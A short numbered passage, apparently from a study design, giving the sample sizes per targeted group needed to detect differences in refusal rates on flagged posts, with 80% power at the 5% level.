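5. All of these figures for each group that the posts target. About 100 flagged posts per group are enough to detect a difference as large as 16% against 33% in refusals (with 80% power at the 5% level). A difference between 10% and 15% requires nearly 700 per group.
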